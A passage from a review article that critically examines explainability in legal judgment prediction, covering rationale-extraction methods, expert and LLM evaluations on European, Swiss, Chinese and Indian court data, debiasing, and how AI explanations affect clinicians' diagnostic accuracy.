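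One example concerned access to a child. The applicant had claimed violations of Articles 6 and 8, and the Court accepted only the Article 8 claim. The model correctly predicted that the Article 6 claim would fail. The contrastive method ranked first a paragraph about a domestic court dismissing a request because the applicant hadn't submitted the required documents. This fits the prediction, and the judges had cited the paragraph too. The method ranked second a paragraph about another person's refusal to cooperate with supervised visits, which if anything supports the applicant. Integrated gradients put most weight on a paragraph that mentioned the child's pleasure at seeing the applicant. All three paragraphs are relevant to the dispute, but a lawyer could not tell from them what the model had predicted.

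In their last experiment, Staliūnaitė and colleagues erased legal concepts, such as types of legal argument, from the model's internal representation. They report that F1 fell by at most 0.26, which was not statistically significant, and conclude that the model does not depend on legal reasoning. This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. They report F1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a fall of 0.26, from 0.39 to 0.13 for rejected claims, is large. The drop may be spurious, because the results come from two sets of cases and the only baseline appears to belong to one of them. The accuracy figures are also consistent with test sets of only about 20 to 30 cases, in which a real effect could easily fail to reach significance. Finally, a classifier could not detect many of the concepts in the representation even before the erasure, so there was little to erase.

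### A corrected dataset

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, returned to the question of whether the Court found a violation, and began by checking the labels. The 2019 dataset labeled 5,263 cases as non-violations, but only 1,143 of them were. Most of the rest were inadmissible. In others, the Court had found a violation, but the keyword search used to create the labels missed the wording of its conclusion. In the dataset that Chalkidis and colleagues released in 2021, 1,005 of 1,045 labels were correct.

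The researchers built a new dataset from English-language documents in the Court's public database, up to December 2025. It contains 15,221 cases with a violation and 1,573 without. The experiments used all the cases without a violation and an equal number with one, chosen to preserve the mix of articles and years. Because of this balance, a model could not do well by predicting a violation every time. LEGAL-BERT read each document in chunks of 512 tokens, and the combined results gave an F1 of 0.77. It scored 0.76 on Article 6 and 0.83 on Article 8.

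### MaRC and ISR

Namazov and colleagues explained the classifier's predictions with two post-hoc methods that extract passages. The first, MaRC (short for Masked Rationale Creation), gives each token i a value λᵢ between 0 and 1 and blends the token with an uninformative filler:

blended tokenᵢ = λᵢ × tokenᵢ + (1 − λᵢ) × filler

It then adjusts all the values together so that the blended text makes the predicted outcome likely and the opposite blend, which swaps λᵢ and 1 − λᵢ, makes it unlikely. It also penalizes selections that keep too much text or isolated tokens. The tokens with high values form the passages.

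The second method, ISR (Instance-Specific Rationale extraction), scores the tokens of each document in seven ways, including attention, integrated gradients, LIME and random numbers. It then gathers runs of high-scoring tokens of various lengths. For each document, it keeps the scoring method and length that select the tokens whose removal changes the model's output most. Namazov and colleagues set a minimum of five tokens per run and allowed several runs per document.

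They evaluated both with normalized sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which use a completely blanked document as the reference point. Higher scores are better on both measures. They also measured the classifier's F1 in predicting the true rulings from the extracted passages alone, where higher is better, and from the text without them, where lower is better. The table shows MaRC, ISR and five of the methods that ISR chooses from.

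| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1, passages alone | F1, passages removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

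MaRC is far ahead on the first two measures, and ISR comes second on comprehensiveness. Taken at face value, these scores mean that MaRC found the text the classifier relied on.

### The lawyers' verdict

Two legal experts then examined ten cases in which the Court had found a violation, five under Article 6 and five under Article 8. Expert A read the facts, knowing the article and the outcome but not the Court's reasoning, and marked the passages that supported the ruling. Expert B saw only the passages extracted by MaRC, ISR or Expert A, and judged whether each set, taken together, supported a violation and whether it was sufficient to conclude that one had occurred.

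MaRC's passages failed on both questions in seven of the ten cases, and ISR's in nine. Expert B often found them incomprehensible. In *Malayevy v. Russia*, a dispute over a flat, Expert B commented that ISR's rationales "do not make any sense at all." ISR had extracted 25 fragments, including "the neighbours . 11 . on 5" and ". f . and the".

Expert A marked whole paragraphs or long unbroken parts of them, which together told the story in order. In *Vassallo v. Hungary*, about children whose mother had kept them in Hungary after a holiday, Expert A marked the sentence stating that on 15 February 2017 the father applied for the return "of the children to Spain based on the Hague Convention." MaRC selected only part of that sentence, "february 2017 the applicant filed an application for the return of". An ISR passage for this case ends with the word "cancelled", so the reader cannot tell what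 the constitutional court had cancelled.

Over the ten cases, Expert A, a lawyer, marked 91 passages totaling 3,959 tokens, and MaRC marked 168 totaling 5,183. Expert A's explanations were therefore shorter, as well as easier to follow. Namazov and colleagues describe them as far more sufficient but do not report how many Expert B accepted. The comparison was also not blind in practice. The classifier's software puts text in lower case and replaces some characters with a marker for unknown symbols, so Expert B could easily have recognized MaRC's passages.

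### What went wrong

The fragments may correctly describe a classifier that relies on text with no legal meaning. The list from *Malayevy v. Russia* gives some support to this. Of the 25 fragments, 14 contain a paragraph number, such as the 11 in "the neighbours . 11 . on 5", and all 25 contain a full stop. Paragraph numbers were the spurious cue that the models used in T.Y.S.S and colleagues' experiments. Those researchers also noticed high scores at the beginnings of sentences and suspected that the model counted sentences to estimate the length of the facts. The new dataset has no inadmissible cases, so paragraph numbers should no longer reveal the label in the same way, but the length of the facts might still differ between the two outcomes. A simple test would be to delete the numbers and check whether the F1 stays at 0.77.

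Another possible explanation for the highlighted full stops is that the classifier stores the meaning of nearby phrases there, as Edin and colleagues' medical coding model probably did with some phrases and nearby punctuation. If so, the classifier may be using the content of the sentence even though the method highlights the full stop.

The methods may also have found relevant text but cut it into unreadable pieces, as MaRC did in *Vassallo v. Hungary*. In *Bul'ková v. Slovakia*, where a domestic court had considered the right to a hearing within a reasonable time, MaRC highlighted hearings that were adjourned because the defendant was absent. A lawyer could well cite these as a cause of delay. Nothing in either method favours complete sentences, and many of the fragments from *Malayevy v. Russia* are exactly five tokens long, the minimum that the researchers had set. Extending each fragment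 to the whole sentence and asking the expert again would show how much of the problem is due to presentation.

Longer extracts are unlikely to solve the whole problem. The earlier studies scored entire paragraphs, and their agreement with lawyers and judges was still partial at best. While the guidelines were being developed, a panel of experts also judged single passages from five other cases and could consult the surrounding text. They found that only 13 of 159 MaRC passages and 8 of 170 ISR passages supported the outcome. Under the guidelines, they had to reject a passage if it left out essential context, so these figures still count some badly cut passages as irrelevant.

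The strongest objection is that each method's faithfulness scores are high for whatever it was designed to maximize. MaRC searches for passages that keep the prediction when they stand alone and weaken it when they are removed, which is nearly what sufficiency and comprehensiveness measure. ISR selects only for the effect of removal, so its comprehensiveness is high, at 0.62, but its sufficiency of 0.28 is hardly better than random.

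A classifier trained on complete documents may also respond erratically to fragments. Removing random passages reduced the classifier's F1 from 0.77 to 0.54, close to guessing, and gave a comprehensiveness of 0.45. Much of every score in that column may therefore come from the classifier reacting to damaged text. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* used the same weakness to inflate scores.

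MaRC did worse on other measures. The classifier reached an F1 of only 0.58 when given just the passages MaRC selected, compared with 0.73 for those selected by attention. Namazov and colleagues also ran the remove-and-retrain test, because the methods extract different amounts of text, which can distort the normalized scores. In this test, they deleted the same share of tokens for every method. Attention did best, although its normalized scores had been no better than random, and ISR beat MaRC. Length probably doesn't explain the reversal between MaRC and ISR, since the reported averages for both are between 500 and 600 tokens per document.

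Namazov and colleagues conclude that the classifier predicts violations on very different grounds from those a lawyer would give, even though the faithfulness scores were high. This follows only if the passages are the model's real reasons, and the conflicting tests do not settle whether they are. The experiment better supports the narrower conclusion that a lawyer given these passages could seldom have used them to justify the ruling.

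### Ten cases and one evaluator

Even the narrower conclusion rests on ten cases per method. Namazov and colleagues explain that they had already spent thousands of euros on annotation. Seven failures out of ten are consistent with a true failure rate from about 35% to 93%, so the difference between MaRC's seven failures and ISR's nine is weak evidence that MaRC fails less often. All ten cases were violations, so the study did not examine how the methods explain a prediction that a claim will fail, the outcome that Staliūnaitė and colleagues found hardest to predict.

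A different lawyer might also have judged differently. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2023) asked two specialists in human rights law to predict the outcome for each alleged violation in 40 cases and mark the words that supported their prediction. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Across 76 case-article pairs, the average was 0.24 and the highest value was 0.56. Agreement was 0.15 for Article 6 and 0.26 for other articles. The specialists explained that Article 6 has many parts and the instructions did not say which one the applicant had invoked.

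Xu and colleagues also compared six classifiers with the specialists, using integrated gradients. Kappa was about 0.12 with one specialist and 0.09 with the other. Giving the classifiers the text of the article raised their micro F1 from around 66 to 74 but left agreement almost unchanged. Disagreement among lawyers explains part of the gap, but the classifiers agreed with either specialist much less than the specialists agreed with each other.

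Deciding whether a fragment makes sense may be easier than choosing the relevant words in a long text. Namazov and colleagues' panel agreed fairly well on single passages, with a kappa-like coefficient of 0.73 for MaRC and 0.53 for ISR, so Expert B's low opinion of the fragments is unlikely to be only a personal view.

### Written reasons from a newer model

LEGAL-BERT, a model from 2020, cannot give reasons in words. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 could, by having it write a legal assessment and a decision for recent cases under Article 10, which protects freedom of expression. The Court's test has four steps: whether the state interfered with the right, whether the law allowed the interference, whether the interference had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. One prompt let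 the model choose its own approach, another set out the four steps as a legal expert had described them, and a third supplied the Court's official guide to Article 10.

Three senior law students compared the assessments of 22 cases with the Court's own and rated each step's comprehensiveness from 1 to 5.

| Prompt | Comprehensiveness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 3.95 | 82% |
| Expert's steps | 4.45 | 77% |
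| Official guide | 4.22 | 77% |
| Always predicting a violation | – | 77% |

The expert's steps improved the reasoning but not the predictions, and no prompt beat the simplest possible guess by more than one case. Assessments with correct predictions scored an average of 4.27, and those with wrong predictions 4.20. Raina and colleagues conclude that measuring accuracy cannot replace judging the reasoning. With 22 cases and few wrong predictions, they could have missed a moderate relationship between accuracy and reasoning quality.

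They did not test faithfulness, but one example raises doubts about it. In *Tergek v. Türkiye*, about printouts sent to a prisoner, GPT-5.4 wrote that its analysis strongly supported a finding that the interference was unlawful. Under the test it was applying, that would already be a violation, but it went on to the remaining steps, so its statement about lawfulness can hardly have settled its decision. The model also generated about 1,700 to 3,600 tokens of reasoning per case that OpenAI does not show to users.

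### Language models as judges of rationales

Because expert evaluation is expensive, Namazov and colleagues tried to replace Expert B with three open language models from 2024: Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Gemma 2. Each model received the same 30 sets of passages and answered the same two questions.

| Judge | Sufficiency, no examples | Sufficiency, with examples | Support, no examples | Support, with examples |
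|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 (27B) | −0.03 | 0.20 | −0.23 | 0.15 |

The figures are kappas for agreement with Expert B. Giving the models four of Expert B's judgments as examples raised Gemma's agreement but lowered Llama's. Even the best result, 0.40, has a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.71, so 30 sets are too few to rank the models. All three models agreed with Expert B that the fragments from *Malayevy v. Russia* were useless, but they were less reliable on sets that were less obviously bad.

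Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. Raina and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro rate GPT-5.4's assessments. The models' ratings of comprehensiveness correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.33, 0.16 and 0.24 respectively). Their ratings agreed with one another more than the students' did, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.41 against 0.09. Raina and colleagues infer that the models share a standard that differs from the human one.

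The students' ratings are an unreliable reference, however. Nearly all were 4 or 5, so the students were usually within a point of one another, but they rarely agreed on which assessments were better. By a rough calculation, even a perfect judge's scores would have a correlation of only about 0.5 with the average of three such ratings. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 may therefore be closer to the best achievable result than it looks.

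## Swiss, Chinese and Indian courts: accuracy against explanation quality

Xu and colleagues found in their Strasbourg experiments that classifiers given the text of the relevant article became more accurate but agreed no better with lawyers. Santosh, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024) tested more systematically whether accuracy and explanations improve together. In *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction*, they compared six ways of training a classifier on cases from the Federal Supreme Court of Switzerland.

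The Court hears appeals against the decisions of lower courts. The dataset contains about 85,000 of its cases from 2000 to 2020, of which 50,000 are in German, 31,000 in French and 4,000 in Italian. The Court dismissed the appeal in more than three-quarters of the 85,000 cases. A classifier predicts from the facts of a case whether the Court approved or dismissed the appeal.

A lawyer and two law students annotated 108 cases, divided equally among the languages and between approved and dismissed appeals. They marked which sentences, or parts of sentences, supported the ruling and which opposed it, and treated the rest as neutral. Earlier collections, including the Strasbourg ones, recorded only supporting text. The annotators could read the whole judgment, so their marks partly reflect the reasons the Court gave.

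The explanations come from occlusion. For 74 of the cases, Santosh and colleagues removed one to four sentences with the same label. If the classifier's confidence fell, they took the removed text to have supported the prediction, and if it rose, to have opposed it. They compared the results with the annotators' labels for about 28,000 altered texts.

In the table, "prediction" is macro F1 on the full test set, and "explanation" is the F1 for identifying text that supports the ruling. The last row gives the score for choosing between "supports" and "opposes" by tossing a coin, as calculated from the make-up of the test set.

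| Training | German: prediction | German: explanation | French: prediction | French: explanation | Italian: prediction | Italian: explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-specific model | 69.08 | 15.10 | 71.78 | 40.24 | 67.82 | 11.24 |
| Multilingual model | 67.92 | 17.46 | 69.24 | 42.77 | 65.28 | 13.48 |
| Language-specific, with translated cases | 70.47 | 18.08 | 71.24 | 43.12 | 69.21 | 14.99 |
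| Multilingual, with translated cases | 68.94 | 20.83 | 71.06 | 45.77 | 69.86 | 15.36 |
| One model for all three languages | 68.74 | 26.97 | 70.82 | 48.51 | 70.62 | 18.82 |
| One model, with translated cases | 70.58 | 21.95 | 71.62 | 45.73 | 71.18 | 19.68 |
| Coin toss | – | 16.5 | – | 43.8 | – | 4.1 |

Santosh and colleagues conclude that better predictions do not necessarily bring better explanations. The German and French results support this. Adding translated cases to the joint model raised its German prediction score by almost two points but lowered its explanation score by five. The French model with the best predictions had the worst explanations. Across the six models, the correlation between the two scores, calculated from the table, is about zero in both languages. In Italian it is about 0.8, perhaps because there were so few Italian cases that material from the other languages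 improved both predictions and explanations. Six models are too few to be sure of any of these correlations.

The French explanations look much better than the others mostly because of the test set. Supporting text is missing from 39% of the altered French texts, compared with 10% of the German and 2% of the Italian ones, so a guess of "supports" is more often right in French. Three of the six French models did worse than a coin toss. For opposing text, no model scored above 4 in any language, which is roughly what a coin toss would score. A few cases also strongly affect the French scores, because the test cases have only 85 supporting passages but yield 1,477 combinations of four, most of which must come from a handful of cases with many such passages.

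The scoring probably makes the explanations look worse than they are. Annotators marked what supported the Court's ruling, but occlusion, as the paper describes it, measures support for the classifier's prediction. If the classifier wrongly predicts a dismissal, occlusion should show a sentence in favor of approval as opposing that prediction, and the test would count this correct result as an error. Neutral sentences are also hard to label correctly, because the label depends on whether the classifier's confidence rises or falls, and removing a sentence nearly always changes that confidence slightly.

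### Changing the name of the lower court

The second Swiss test needs no labels for supporting or opposing text. The facts of each case include the name of the court whose decision is under appeal. Santosh and colleagues replaced this name, about seven words in a text of 350, with the names of other lower courts. The court's name has no legal bearing on the strength of an appeal, so the prediction should stay the same.

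Substituting names often changed the predicted probability of approval. Depending on the model and language, some names lowered it by an average of 1.3 to 6.1 percentage points, and others raised it by 1.3 to 6.5. Between 0.6% and 9.2% of the substitutions reversed the prediction. In German, the substitutions pushed all six models more towards dismissal than approval, and the French models mostly shifted the same way. In Italian, the separately trained models shifted more towards approval and the joint models more towards dismissal.

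The two joint models scored highest in Italian on both prediction and explanation, but about 9% of their Italian predictions changed with the court's name, compared with 1.3% for the language-specific model. A developer choosing a model by accuracy and agreement with lawyers would have picked one of the two most dependent on this legally irrelevant detail.

The size of the bias is less certain. Appeals from some courts may succeed more often, in which case the classifier has learned a real pattern that it should not use. A court's name can also indicate the area of law, so replacing it may place a criminal case before a social insurance court, a combination absent from the training data. The Swiss study also lacks the baseline of harmless edits that Yang and colleagues recommend.

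### Writing the rationale before the prediction

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Interactivity and Interpretability*, built a system that generates an explanation first and uses it to make the prediction, whereas occlusion explains a prediction afterwards. The system was trained and tested on 89,768 Chinese criminal cases. It generates two short rationales from the facts, one for the charge and one for the sentence, and the training examples for these were extracts from the courts' own reasoning. A second network then uses the facts and the rationales to predict the charge and the prison term. In one robbery case, the rationale for the charge is that the defendant took the victim's property by violence, and the rationale for the sentence is that he later surrendered and returned the money.

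The baselines are end-to-end models, which predict directly from the facts. One of them, LADAN, is designed to distinguish between law articles that are easily confused. The last row gives the results when Wu and colleagues replaced the generated rationales with the court's real ones.

| System | Charge: micro F1 | Charge: macro F1 | Prison term within 25% (%) | Law article: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
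| Transformer, end-to-end | 94.39 | 76.66 | 26.35 | 48.84 |
| RoBERTa, end-to-end | 94.71 | 78.22 | 32.10 | 48.87 |
| LADAN, end-to-end | 94.73 | 78.24 | 32.60 | 53.46 |
| Transformer, generated rationales | 95.21 | 79.94 | 33.15 | 55.81 |
| Transformer, court's rationales | 99.18 | 93.14 | 48.95 | 55.81 |

Writing a rationale first did not reduce accuracy, and it helped most with rare charges. On the ten rarest, macro F1 was 51.49, compared with 45.30 for LADAN. However, the rationale cannot explain the whole improvement, because the score for predicting the law article also rose, and the system makes that prediction from the facts alone. That score probably rose because the predictions share a network and are trained together.

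The last row is good evidence that the rationales influence the predicted charge and prison term, since changing the rationales changed the predictions. In a fraud case, the generated penalty rationale left out the defendant's surrender, and the system predicted 42 months. With the court's rationale, it predicted 36 months, the actual sentence. A judge could similarly correct a rationale and have the system make a new prediction.

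Influence on the prediction is only part of faithfulness. The second network also receives the facts, so it can reach a charge for reasons that the rationale never mentions. The rationale may also contain the answer, as in the fraud case, where both the court's charge rationale and the generated one end by stating that the conduct was fraud. The first network had already determined the charge, and nothing explains how. Models that select a passage and predict from it alone have the same problem.

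Removing the facts from the second step would give a stronger guarantee of faithfulness, because the prediction could then depend only on the rationale. One variant, built on a simpler network, appears to have done this. Its macro F1 for the charge was 75.32, compared with 70.74 when the same network used the facts alone. But its predictions of prison terms were less accurate, with the share within 25% of the true term falling from 29.05% to 18.44%. The penalty rationales evidently lacked much of the information needed to predict the term.

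*JPO* (2026) looks more closely than earlier work at whether the written reasoning matters. It trains a model to predict criminal judgments from reasoning written by a "teacher" model that knows the outcome. In early experiments, the teacher started from the judgment and worked backwards to justify it. When a prompt made the teacher reason forwards from the facts, the trained model predicted the sentence better. It was also more likely to change its prediction correctly when legal experts altered one decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs. The paper takes this as evidence that the reasoning drives the prediction, but a model could respond to a changed fact without using what it wrote about that fact.

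*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tested whether language models' verdicts depend on the legal authority they cite, such as a statute or precedent. Seven open models cited the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their answers. When the researchers replaced that authority with an unrelated one without changing the facts, the verdict changed in at most 21.7% of cases on a benchmark of American case law, and in 30.0% to 76.7% on Strasbourg and US Supreme Court cases. A correct citation is therefore weak evidence that the verdict depended on it. However, a low rate of changed verdicts does not necessarily mean that a model does not use the law, because a careful lawyer might also disregard an irrelevant statute and reach the same verdict.

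### Irrelevant phrases behind correct judgments

A model can also reach the correct judgment from the wrong facts. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, looked for such errors by measuring how phrases affect the output in combination, which a list with one score per phrase cannot show. For a set S of phrases, the basic measure is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T), summed over all subsets T of S

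where v(T) is the model's score for the judgment when only the phrases in T are visible, and |S| and |T| are the numbers of phrases in the two sets. In the invented note "denies chest pain", the risk was 0.20 with neither part, 0.20 with "denies", 0.80 with "chest pain" and 0.10 with both. The effect of "chest pain" by itself is +0.60, that of "denies" is 0, and that of the combination is 0.10 − 0.20 − 0.80 + 0.20 = −0.70. The last number captures the negation. The full method also includes "or" effects, for phrases of which any one is enough.

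Chen and colleagues applied this to four models with 7 to 14 billion weights, two of them specialized in law, using 100 cases from each of five datasets. Senior lawyers chose ten phrases per case, and masking every combination of them gives 1,024 versions of each case. Sixteen legal experts and volunteers then sorted the phrases into relevant, irrelevant and forbidden. The forbidden phrases mainly described things that someone other than the defendant had done. An effect counts as reliable if it comes from relevant phrases without any forbidden ones. Overall, more than half of the effects were unreliable.

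In one case, Andy chases Charlie with an axe, bites him and injures him slightly. Bob then hits Charlie with a shovel and kills him. SaulLM, a legal model, correctly gave "assault" as the judgment for Andy. "Slightly injured" raised its score for that answer by 0.47 and "bit" raised it by 0.33. But "with a shovel" raised it by 0.93 and "death" lowered it by 1.04, although both describe what Bob did. Only 41.5% of the effects were reliable for SaulLM, compared with 44.5% for BAI-Law, a Chinese legal model.

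These percentages exaggerate the influence of irrelevant text, because they add up the sizes of the effects and ignore their signs. Suppose a relevant phrase adds 1 to the score, one irrelevant phrase adds 1 and another subtracts 1. The irrelevant phrases cancel out, but only a third of the effects count as reliable. In most of the tests, such cancellation removed more than 60% of the total. The labels are also open to dispute. Andy and Bob were co-defendants who had deceived Charlie together, so a court might consider Bob's acts when judging Andy. Three of the 16 annotators marked "hit" as relevant.

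Chen and colleagues argue that the explanation is faithful because the effects add up to the model's score for every masked version. The formula guarantees this for any model, regardless of how it works internally. The effects exactly summarize the model's outputs for these 1,024 texts, but most of the texts have gaps that no real case would have. The method is also limited to short, simple cases because each extra phrase doubles the number of versions.

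Another example is more convincing because it needs no masking. Two men rob a victim at knifepoint. SaulLM's judgment is robbery if the victim is a judge, a lawyer or a police officer, but "not mentioned" if he is a volunteer or a programmer. The case scored well, with more than 80% of its effects reliable, yet an irrelevant word still decided the outcome. This is only one case, and small models can be sensitive to any change of wording.

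### Training on judges' reasons in India

Researchers in India have tried to teach models to explain their predictions as legal experts would. *ILDC for CJPE* (Malik, Sanjay and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Indian Legal Documents Corpus (ILDC), which contains 34,816 Supreme Court judgments from 1947 to April 2020, according to *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario* (2024). Five legal experts marked the decisive text in 56 of the judgments. The best model predicted 78% of rulings correctly, compared with 94% for the experts, and its explanations differed significantly from theirs.

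On ILDC, by contrast, *Pre-trained Language Models for the Legal Domain* (2022) found that further training on Indian legal text made models more accurate and also brought the text they relied on closer to the passages experts had marked. The extra training taught the models about the law and language of the cases, while the Swiss methods mostly added translations of existing cases. That could explain the different results, but nobody has tested it.

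*Legal Judgment Reimagined* (Nigam, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) introduced PredEx, a much larger dataset. Ten law students went through 15,222 judgments and extracted the passages pivotal to the judge's reasoning. Nigam and colleagues then trained Llama-2-7B, a small open model, to predict whether an appeal succeeded and to explain why. Half of the appeals in the test set succeeded, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. ROUGE-L measures, from 0 to 1, how much of the experts' wording an explanation shares in the same order. A legal expert rated 50 explanations per model from 1 to 5.

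| Model | Accuracy, prediction only (%) | Accuracy, with explanation (%) | ROUGE-L | Expert's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 78.22 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 58.08 | 50.81 | 0.26 | 2.24 |
| Llama-2-7B | 57.26 | 50.25 | 0.21 | 3.06 |
| Llama-2-7B, trained on explanations | 51.90 | 52.24 | 0.44 | 2.84 |

The results do not support the claim in the paper's summary that this training markedly improved accuracy. Llama's accuracy rose by only two points, staying close to guessing, when it had to give an explanation, and fell by more than five points when it only had to predict. Training on predictions without explanations lowered it just as much, to 51.77%, so the explanations probably did not cause the drop. The models received only the last 1,000 words of each judgment, which may be one reason they did so much worse than RoBERTa. On 54 ILDC cases, training raised accuracy from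 43% to 57%, a difference of only eight cases.

Training doubled the overlap with the experts' wording, but the only rater, an expert who was also one of the paper's authors, scored the trained model's explanations slightly lower than the untrained model's. Of the trained model's 50 explanations, 14 were rated 4 (comparable to the original) or higher, against 15 for the untrained model. On ILDC, the averages were 3.30 and 3.65, but the paper is inconsistent about which model got which. An average rating of about 3 ("partially accurate") for a model whose predictions were no better than guesses suggests that a fairly good legal explanation is weak evidence that the prediction is right.

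A model can be more accurate than this while also giving explanations. *Vichara* (Nair and Anish, 2026) breaks each appeal down into separate legal decisions before predicting the result and writing a structured explanation. With GPT-4o mini, it reached an F1 of 81.5 on PredEx, slightly better than RoBERTa's 78.3, and 80.3 on the expert-annotated part of ILDC. Both the model and the procedure differ from those in the earlier study, so the results don't show that the explanations caused the improvement. Neither study tested whether the explanations were faithful.

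### Removing bias and keeping explanations faithful

A developer would want to remove both the bias from Swiss court names and the bias from the robbery victim's occupation. In October 2026, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag examined how trying to remove such biases affects explanations in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*. Using 11,000 Strasbourg cases, they had LEGAL-BERT predict which articles the applicants had invoked.

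The method draws on a theory from social psychology that people stereotype groups by how warm and competent those groups seem. During training, a penalty pushes apart the model's representations of the two words in each of 38 pairs of opposites related to these qualities. A control experiment used the same words paired at random. Each version has its own ordinary model for comparison, and the figures are averages over five training runs.

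Fairness is the difference in how often the model predicts that an applicant invoked an article between cases that contain words for gender or for ethnic minorities and cases that don't. Faithfulness is the sufficiency of SHAP explanations, measured on the top-scoring 5% of tokens.

| Measure | Better if | Ordinary model | With penalty | Ordinary model (control) | Random pairs (control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
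| Macro F1 | Higher | 0.670 | 0.656 | 0.661 | 0.657 |
| Gap by gender | Lower | 0.149 | 0.156 | 0.157 | 0.151 |
| Gap by ethnicity | Lower | 0.119 | 0.117 | 0.121 | 0.121 |
| SHAP sufficiency | Lower | 0.128 | 0.170 | 0.123 | 0.162 |

The penalty did not make the model fairer, and accuracy fell slightly in four of the five runs. Sufficiency got worse in all five. It also worsened with integrated gradients, the other explanation method the study tried, rising from 0.126 to 0.195. The study did not test LIME. The random pairs had almost the same effects, so the warmth and competence of the words evidently did not cause them.

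The fairness measure is crude. Of the 1,000 test cases, 931 contain a gender word, which leaves only 69 for comparison. A gap between groups may also reflect differences in the articles applicants invoke rather than bias. Scores on a second measure, which accounts for the articles invoked, did not improve consistently.

It is also doubtful whether the explanations became less faithful. If SHAP had found the words that mattered, keeping more of them should bring the prediction closer to the original. But for the ordinary model, sufficiency barely changed, from 0.129 with 1% of the tokens to 0.128 with 10%. With the penalty, it worsened from 0.160 to 0.180. The scores may therefore depend mostly on how each model reacts to text made up almost entirely of mask tokens, a limitation that El Kacemi and colleagues partly acknowledge. They also computed the SHAP scores from only 128 altered copies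 of texts up to 512 tokens long, too few to estimate a score for every token reliably.

The penalty did not change the gaps, so the experiment cannot show how successful debiasing would affect explanations. T.Y.S.S and colleagues removed misleading cues from a Strasbourg model, but they measured only the plausibility of its highlights. El Kacemi and colleagues conclude that fairness has to be measured directly, because an auditor who tracked only the explanation scores would have seen a clear change and might have taken it for a change in fairness. This conclusion does not depend on how one interprets sufficiency.

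## What explanations do to the people who read them

An explanation is useful to a doctor or lawyer if it helps them accept a model's correct outputs and reject its wrong ones. Someone who follows a wrong output in a case they would have judged correctly alone is over-relying on the model, a tendency also called automation bias. Physicians' and laypeople's ratings of chatbot answers can't be used to measure over-reliance, because they record how good an answer seems and not what the raters would have decided. Measuring it requires an experiment in which people make decisions with and without the explanation, on both correct and wrong outputs.

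### Highlights on chest x-rays

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested how image models, rather than language models, affected the diagnoses of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest x-rays, and estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Their baseline accuracy, measured on two cases without AI, was 73.0%. Six other cases came with predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the participants also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

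| Predictions | Change from baseline, no explanation (points) | Change from baseline, with explanation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have helped somewhat, but even a 7.2-point gain would have left clinicians less accurate than with no AI.

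The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians' accuracy fell even though the biased models' explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Even a faithful explanation helps only if the reader recognizes a bad reason in it, and highlighting a patch of bone doesn't show why the model used it.

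The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions. It was 88.5% when they also saw highlights, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

### Written reasons

A language model can state its reasons in words, which might be easier to judge than a highlight. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups, which all diagnosed the same 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. The first group had no AI. The second saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, the third saw its five most likely diagnoses with a short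 justification for each, and the fourth saw step-by-step reasoning that led to a diagnosis.

The last two columns of the table show how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's when its diagnosis and explanation were both right or both wrong.

| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (points) | Matched GPT-4 when it was right | Matched GPT-4 when it was wrong |
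|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 90.8% | 30.4% |

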